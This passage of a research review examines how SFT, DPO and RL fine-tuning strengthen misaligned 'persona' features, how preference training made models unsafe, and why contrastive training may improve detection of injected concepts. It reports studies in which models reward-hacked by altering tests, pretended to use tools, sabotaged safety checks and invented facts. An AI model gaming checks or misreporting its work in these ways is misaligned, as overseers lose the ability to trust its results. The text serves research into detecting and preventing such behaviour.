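Strengthening the suppressed features also reduced misalignment. In the Llama model trained on medical advice, steering towards a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's finding about assistant features therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o.

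Both groups used sparse autoencoders trained before the fine-tuning, so neither could have found a persona that fine-tuning created from nothing. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may not only strengthen and weaken characters but also damage the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. If so, some of the bad behaviour would come from this damage, and not only from a change in which character the model plays.

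### What earlier safety training changes

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the usual safety data. This made little difference under SFT, but the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned under RL than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model trains on its own answers.

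The formulas for selecting a character give the same prediction. Suppose a toxic character starts with a weight of 0.1% in a safety-trained model and 1% in a helpful-only one, and would be 1,000 times as likely as the other characters to write a particular bad answer. Under SFT, the push on that character is 0.50 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. Under RL, suppose its answers earn an average reward of 1 and the others' earn 0.1. The pushes are then 0.0009 and 0.0089, a tenfold difference. (All these numbers are invented.)

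The rarity of a toxic character might also explain why the ordinary o3-mini never learned to earn a high reward for bad health advice. But both versions of o3-mini scored 0% for misalignment before RL, so any difference in the character's starting weight was too small to detect with the 44 prompts. Safety training may also have changed something else, such as how readily the model sampled wrong answers of any kind.

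### Preference methods

None of these experiments used contrastive training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, but they measured how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests instead of testing for emergent misalignment. They trained four open models on 390 harmful questions. SFT used an unsafe answer as the target. Preference training used the same answer as the chosen response and a safe answer, usually a refusal, as the rejected one. They later tried to restore safety with each method, using other datasets.

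ORPO, which adds a contrastive term to the ordinary SFT loss, was the most effective method for making models unsafe and the only one that worked on Gemma 2. DPO was the best at restoring safety, but it tended to lower the model's performance on other tasks. How well DPO makes models unsafe is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues group it with most of the SFT methods in one comparison and call it "largely ineffective" in another.

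The four SFT methods use the same loss but train different parameters. IA3 had hardly any effect, while the other three made most models much less safe. The choice of which parameters to train can therefore matter as much as the choice between an imitation loss and a contrastive loss.

The kinds of harm depended mainly on the data. Once a model had become unsafe, it gave the most unsafe answers in similar categories, whatever the starting model or method. After realignment, the worst categories again depended on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so it remains unknown whether harmful DPO strengthens a toxic persona. In ordinary post-training, DPO made persona vectors for evil and sycophancy less effective, but that training was meant to favor the better answers.

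### Misalignment from reward hacking

A model can also pick up bad behaviour during RL without anyone intending to reward it. In reward hacking, it finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack in its own training environments became misaligned more broadly, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

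Wang and colleagues studied hacking in two models. One, from the o3-mini family, had learned it during RL and did it on about 80% of tasks by the end. The other, GPT-4o, was trained by SFT on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. Neither model gave misaligned answers to the 44 prompts. Both became more likely to pretend to have used tools they lacked and to remove safety checks, but only GPT-4o invented more facts.

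In GPT-4o, learning to hack strengthened the toxic persona feature, though less than training on bad advice did. Steering with a deception feature made the model pretend to use tools more often, and steering with a feature for descriptions of crimes made it sabotage safety checks more often. Learning to hack may therefore strengthen a somewhat different set of features than training on bad advice does. But the researchers examined only the model that learned to hack through SFT, so again there is no list of features for RL.

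*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) shows that a monitor can detect reward hacking from a model's activations while the model is still generating text. This is useful for oversight, but a monitor can work without identifying any persona or the objective that strengthened it.

### The same features by different routes?

SFT and RL probably strengthen many of the same characters, since similar bad behaviour generalises under both and the characters named in o3-mini's reasoning are much like those behind GPT-4o's toxic persona feature. The proportions probably differ, because RL depends more on how often the model already plays each character.

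Which features rise seems to depend more on the data than on the objective, but this is partly because researchers have varied the data much more. Even with SFT alone, the topic of the data doesn't determine how misaligned a model becomes. Vetter and colleagues found web pages that strongly activate the misaligned features and trained models on them as answers, after light cleaning. The most misaligned Gemma 3 model had a misalignment rate of 4.6%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, gave a rate of up to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Similar questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0% at the same learning rate.

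The form of the text, or the fact that a model wrote it, therefore matters as well as its content. RL always trains on answers written by a model, so researchers who compare it with SFT on human text could mistake the effect of model-written text for an effect of the reward.

No published study appears to compare persona features after matched SFT, DPO and RL. In the closest study, *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained the same models with SFT and RL on prompts from the same source, and found that RL left the models' representations closer to the original than SFT did. They did not examine persona features.

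Researchers could start with an open model that already has a sparse autoencoder, such as Gemma 3 27B, and train copies of it on the same medical questions. One copy would be trained by SFT on bad answers, one by DPO with bad answers preferred to good ones, and one by GRPO with a grader that rewards bad advice. A fourth, trained by SFT on the model's own highest-scoring bad answers, would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text's source. Each copy would need a matching control trained towards good advice, and researchers should run the whole experiment on both a safety-trained model and a helpful-only one.

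The comparison should use checkpoints with similar misalignment rates, because a more misaligned model will probably show larger changes in every persona feature. Researchers should measure the features of all the copies on the same text, and could use a crosscoder to find features missing from the existing dictionary. Steering each copy away from the features that rose in the others would show whether the copies depend on the same features. The DPO copy would also show whether explicitly rejecting good answers suppresses the assistant features more than imitating bad answers does.

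## Why a contrast between two answers might build a model of the self

In the Olmo 3.1 training runs, the model learned to distinguish injection trials from controls only when the loss favoured better answers over worse ones, and nobody has shown why. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training is key to the ability, but say they did not identify the mechanisms behind the change.

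The result is puzzling because none of the 5,000 preference pairs involved an injection. An explanation has to show how learning from ordinary answers about code or science could change the model's response to an injection. The possible explanations below are mostly inferred from how the losses work, and only some have been published.

### Comparison with an earlier self

DPO can look like self-comparison. For each answer, it uses $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes as the model's implicit reward. This quantity grows as the model gives the answer a higher probability relative to its frozen copy. A model trained on it might learn to keep track of its own preferences, but this is an inference from the formula, not a published explanation of concept detection.

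The comparison with the frozen copy can matter more than which answer the model ends up preferring, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Let $\delta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, and let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in reward. The ideal solution is

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

As an invented example, suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 30 units, so that $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-30$, with $\Delta r=2$ and $\beta=0.1$. Then $\delta^*=-10$. Training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer by exactly the right amount, 20 units, but the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

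However, the training program makes this comparison, not the network. The network processes the prompt with the chosen answer and the prompt with the rejected answer in separate passes. The program then adds up the log-probabilities, subtracts the reference model's, and calculates the gradient. The network never receives the ratio as an input. In Macar and colleagues' runs, the program computed the reference values once, before training began.

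The run without a reference model is strong evidence against this explanation, because it scored almost as well as standard DPO. SFT also uses the model's own probabilities, so learning from them would not explain why DPO differs from SFT.

### Letting the network see both answers

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, argue that standard DPO makes too little use of the comparison in its data. An ordinary policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ sees only the prompt. They derive a policy $\pi(y\mid x,y')$ that also sees an alternative answer $y'$, and judge both kinds of policy by

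$$\mathcal{V}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The reference model generates $y'$ and the policy generates $y$. $P$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$, and $\Psi$ is an increasing function, such as the log-odds. A policy that is given $y'$ can produce the best reply to it, so it does at least as well as a policy that isn't. The best reply to a particular $y'$ is also the same for any $\Psi$ or reference model.

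Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time, and the reference model writes all three equally often. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds of these preferences, a policy that isn't shown the alternative averages zero whatever it writes, while one that is shown the alternative can always write the answer that usually beats it and score $\ln 9\approx2.2$.

Showing the model the alternative answer doesn't help if $\Psi(P)$ is proportional to $c(x,y)-c(x,y')$ for some function $c$, because the same answer is then best whatever the alternative. DPO assumes preferences of this kind, since it sets the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal to the difference between their rewards. Li and colleagues argue, however, that human preferences often depend on which options people compare.

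Their version of the DPO loss puts each answer in the context of the other. Let $s(y\mid y')$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ under the model when it also sees $y'$, minus the log-probability of $y$ under the reference model, which sees only the prompt. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c\mid y_r)-s(y_r\mid y_c)\,]\big)$$

The model can now lower the loss by working out whether the answer in its context is the better or worse of the two. After training, it receives only the prompt, as usual. Compared with standard DPO, the method raised Mistral 7B's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 16.3% to 23.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 32.6% to 35.3%. Llama did not improve on another benchmark, which corrects for length.

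Li and colleagues call this "intrinsic self-reflection" and suggest that training distils it into the weights. But they measured answer quality and did not test whether the model monitors its internal states. A better answer to an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the model still compares answers.

Their argument still helps narrow the explanation for Olmo. Standard DPO improved Olmo's score even though the network never had two answers to compare, so the contrast must have worked through the weight updates. If comparing answers inside the network also helps, a model trained with InSPO should detect injections better than one trained with DPO from the same checkpoint. Nobody appears to have tested this.

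### What two answers have in common

Another possibility is that contrast matters because it removes whatever the two answers share. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities. Each can be split using

$$s=\tfrac12(g_c+g_r),\qquad d=\tfrac12(g_c-g_r)$$

SFT on the chosen answer moves the model along $s+d$, and SFT on the rejected answer moves it along $s-d$, where $s$ is the part the two updates share and $d$ is the part that differs. DPO moves the model along $d$ alone. The shared part would include fluent English, the subject of the question and a chat assistant's manner, while $d$ would include whatever makes one answer better.

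If the shared part is much larger, SFT on the chosen answers and SFT on the rejected ones should have similar effects, and their effects were the same to within the margin of error. This explanation is an inference from the published controls, since Macar and colleagues didn't measure the gradients.

SFT is not entirely free of contrast, however. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so subtracting that average changes nothing:

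$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

SFT moves the model towards whatever distinguishes the example answers from its own. When Olmo imitates Qwen's answers, much of that difference may be style. DPO on the same data moves Olmo towards whatever distinguishes a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The effect of training may therefore depend on which texts it contrasts.

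The runs with altered labels fit this account only partly. Reversing the labels turns $d$ into $-d$, and shuffling them makes $d$ cancel on average. The model started at −11.5 and scored +14.4 after standard DPO and −21.8 after reversed DPO. If the effects simply add, the labels moved the score 18 points in either direction around a midpoint of −3.7. That midpoint is about 8 points above the starting score, so DPO also raised the score regardless of the labels. The shuffled run suggests a rise of 12 points. Cancellation doesn't predict this rise, which may only reflect a tendency of DPO to bring negative scores back towards chance.

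Preference pairs about code could affect an answer about injected thoughts because a real network uses the same weights for all its answers. In the earlier example, the three logits were free, so DPO on answers A and B left the logit of C unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared weights with three answers and one adjustable weight $\theta$, which makes the probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Each probability starts at one third. If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third and favour the first, training raises $\theta$.

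At $\theta=1$, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second answer has lost the most probability, although it appears in few pairs and has the highest true reward. Training on code could similarly change Olmo's answer about injected thoughts, but the example doesn't explain why the change would make Olmo's answer more accurate.

For preference training to improve detection of injected thoughts, good and bad answers would have to differ in something that an injection also disturbs. Coherence is a plausible candidate, because a weak model more often drifts off topic or contradicts itself. A signal that some content doesn't fit its context would then help to tell the two answers apart, and an injected thought about garlic doesn't fit its context either. If so, preference training might improve detection of anything out of place, whether it comes from the text or from altered activations.

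The evidence for this idea is mixed. In Macar and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 27B, the model detected the injected concept "garlic" on every trial but never detected "mirrors" or "irony", which suit a conversation about whether an AI has thoughts. With "mirrors" injected, it denied noticing anything and went on to discuss the limits of self-perception. But it also never detected "silk" or "pillows", which don't suit the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1, meanwhile, did best on abstract nouns such as "justice".

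A direct test would use two sets of preference pairs. The rejected answer would differ from the preferred one only by a misplaced phrase in the first set, and only by a factual error that reads naturally in the second. If coherence is the link, training on the first set should improve detection more.

### A default "No"

Preference training might instead teach the model to say no unless it has strong evidence. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to chosen ones, and a weak model's answers probably contain many unsupported claims. Olmo might learn to withhold such claims in general, including the claim that it has detected a thought.

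Macar and colleagues found gates in Gemma that promote "No" by default, and they suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. The idea that rejected answers in generic preference data create this default is an inference that goes beyond what they published.

Safety pairs scored lowest on their own, at +3.8 points, compared with +8.7 for science pairs and +11.9 for general ones. Leaving out the safety pairs lowered the full score only from +14.4 to +11.5. These results count against the idea that the default came mainly from learning to refuse, since safety pairs should then have mattered most. A broader explanation, that the model learns to avoid unsupported claims, fits better because a small model makes such claims in every subject. However, pairs that favoured tentative wording had no effect on detection in finished models, so a general habit of caution may not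 be enough.

A larger problem is that saying no more often changes the model's threshold for saying yes, not its sensitivity to injections. A default "No" could still explain Olmo's scores if injections mainly add noise to its answers, but it can't explain Gemma's results with the refusal direction removed.

Yin, Ni and colleagues found that when DPO took probability away from answers, it moved to outputs the model already favoured. Suppressing rejected answers therefore doesn't automatically favour "No" either. If the Olmo SFT checkpoint answers "Yes" on most control trials, as the noise explanation implies, suppression alone should make it answer "Yes" more often. Instead, its false positives fell to about zero.

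Some published runs only raise the probability of the chosen answers, but none only lower the probability of the rejected ones. Researchers could add such a run, with a KL penalty to keep the text coherent. It should reproduce most of DPO's effect if a learned "No" is the cause, but much less if cancellation is the cause, because what the two answers share would no longer cancel out.

### Connecting detection to the answer

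*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) gives an account of post-training that could apply here. In this account, a model detects a concept, routes it to a behaviour such as answering or refusing, and then generates the text. Post-training mainly changes the routing. Frank studied how nine open models from five developers handle questions that are politically sensitive in China.

Detection means that a probe can read the concept from the model's activations, even on topics left out of the probe's training. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the behaviour but leaves detection intact. "Routing" describes a function rather than a part of the network that anyone has located.

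The distinction is useful for understanding GLM-Z1-9B, which answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, although it had shown in English that it knew about the same events. Frank also reports that removing a political direction ended refusals in five models, whereas removing unrelated directions had small and inconsistent effects. Removing a direction based on a wider range of topics worked less well, lowering refusals in Qwen3-8B only from 23.6% to about 18%.

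According to Frank, Yi-1.5-9B shows detection without routing, because probes identify the sensitive questions but the model never refuses them in English. Frank shows that with 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on held-out topics means much. The evidence for Yi is weaker than for the other models because the published held-out results don't include it. Frank excluded Yi from the main analysis because of data quality.

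So far, people have extended the routing idea to concept injection only in informal discussion. On this account, the model already has information about the altered activations, and preference training connects that information to the yes-or-no answer. This fits the findings that the Olmo base model can often locate an altered sentence and that one constant bias vector greatly improves Gemma's reports.

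The Qwen model studied by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had information that it didn't use by default. The document that raised its detection rate also raised the mutual information between nine injected concepts and the concepts the model named, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. This doesn't show that preference training made the information usable.

Supervised fine-tuning on injection examples can also teach a model to detect injected concepts, so contrast isn't the only way to make this connection. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model named an injected concept, "volcano", that it had never encountered in that training.

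But the analogy with refusal is incomplete, because refusal training shows a model sensitive requests together with the response it should give, whereas generic preference pairs never show it an injection. The routing account describes what might change inside the network, but it doesn't explain why contrast between ordinary answers would cause that change. It has to be combined with another explanation, such as a shared signal for content that doesn't fit.

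Researchers could test this by training probes to recognise injections in Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints, then testing the probes on concepts left out of their training. Without held-out concepts, a probe could succeed by recognising the particular vectors the researchers had added. If the probes were equally accurate at both checkpoints but the model's answers were better after DPO, that would support the routing explanation. Higher probe accuracy after DPO would suggest that the training had improved detection itself.

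### Reinforcement learning also contrasts answers

These explanations concern preference pairs, but RL compares answers too. GRPO gives answer $i$ an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Follow the Winners* (2026) presents this beside DPO in the same notation. If one answer in a group of four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out. Apart from any KL penalty, GRPO therefore learns only from differences between the model's own answers.

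Some algebra makes the resemblance to DPO exact. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability in a group of $N$. Before dividing by $\sigma_r$, and leaving out clipping and any KL penalty, the average update is

$$\frac1N\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

When GRPO's rewards are 0 or 1, only pairs of one right and one wrong answer contribute to the update. Each pair adds the right answer's gradient minus the wrong one's, the same kind of difference that DPO uses. A group of eight answers with two right ones contains 12 such pairs. DPO weights each pair according to how far the model already favours the chosen answer, while GRPO gives all the pairs in a group the same weight.

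If we again ignore clipping, PPO's expected update contains the same contrast, because the choice of baseline doesn't change the expected update. When SFT uses a model's own correct answers, its first expected update also points in the same direction. So if contrast in the updates alone explains better detection, both methods should improve detection somewhat.

In RL, one model writes all the answers, so what it learns can't come from a difference between a strong and a weak model. Studying a model trained only by RL would help separate the effect of preferring better answers from the effect of differences between the Qwen models.

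No published study appears to have tested self-monitoring, by concept injection or any other method, in a model trained by RL alone. In the closest study, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the RL-Zero model trained on code became worse at recalling entity-task pairs, even though a probe could still decode them. Steering the model towards the probe's answer recovered part of the loss, so RL may have weakened the connection between the information inside the model and its output. But that information came from the text rather than the model's own state, and the result comes from a single training run.

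Chen, Wang and colleagues found that RL on mathematical answers didn't reliably improve models' judgements of solutions. This is only indirect evidence, because judging a solution is a different ability from detecting an altered activation.

A proper test should include a copy of the model trained with random rewards, which would serve the same purpose as shuffled preference labels. G. and Lindsey cite earlier work showing that clipping in PPO and GRPO can lower a model's entropy even when rewards are random. Lower entropy could make a model answer "No" more consistently without making it better at detecting injections. The results would be most informative if real rewards improved detection and random rewards did not.

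### Predictions and results so far

| Explanation | Where it comes from | Main prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier self | Inference from the DPO formula | Removing the reference ends the effect | Fails: +12.8 points without it, +14.4 with it |
| Comparison inside the network | Li and colleagues propose it for answer quality; extending it to self-monitoring is an inference | InSPO improves detection more than DPO | Untested; standard DPO works without it |
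| Cancelling what answers share | Inference from the gradients | SFT on chosen and on rejected answers has similar effects; shuffled labels have none | SFT prediction holds; shuffled labels still raise the score by 12 points |
| Signal for content that doesn't fit | Inference | Pairs that differ in coherence improve detection most | Untested; evidence from individual concepts is mixed |
| Default "No" | Gates published; their origin in rejected answers is an inference | Lowering rejected answers alone gives most of the effect | Untested; false positives fall, but safety pairs help least |
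| Routing | Frank proposes it for political censorship; the analogy with injections is informal | Probes do equally well before and after DPO, while answers improve | Untested on the SFT and DPO checkpoints; the base model has some of the information |
| Contrast between any better and worse answers | Inference from the DPO and RL gradients | RL alone, and SFT on the model's own correct answers, improve detection | No published test found |
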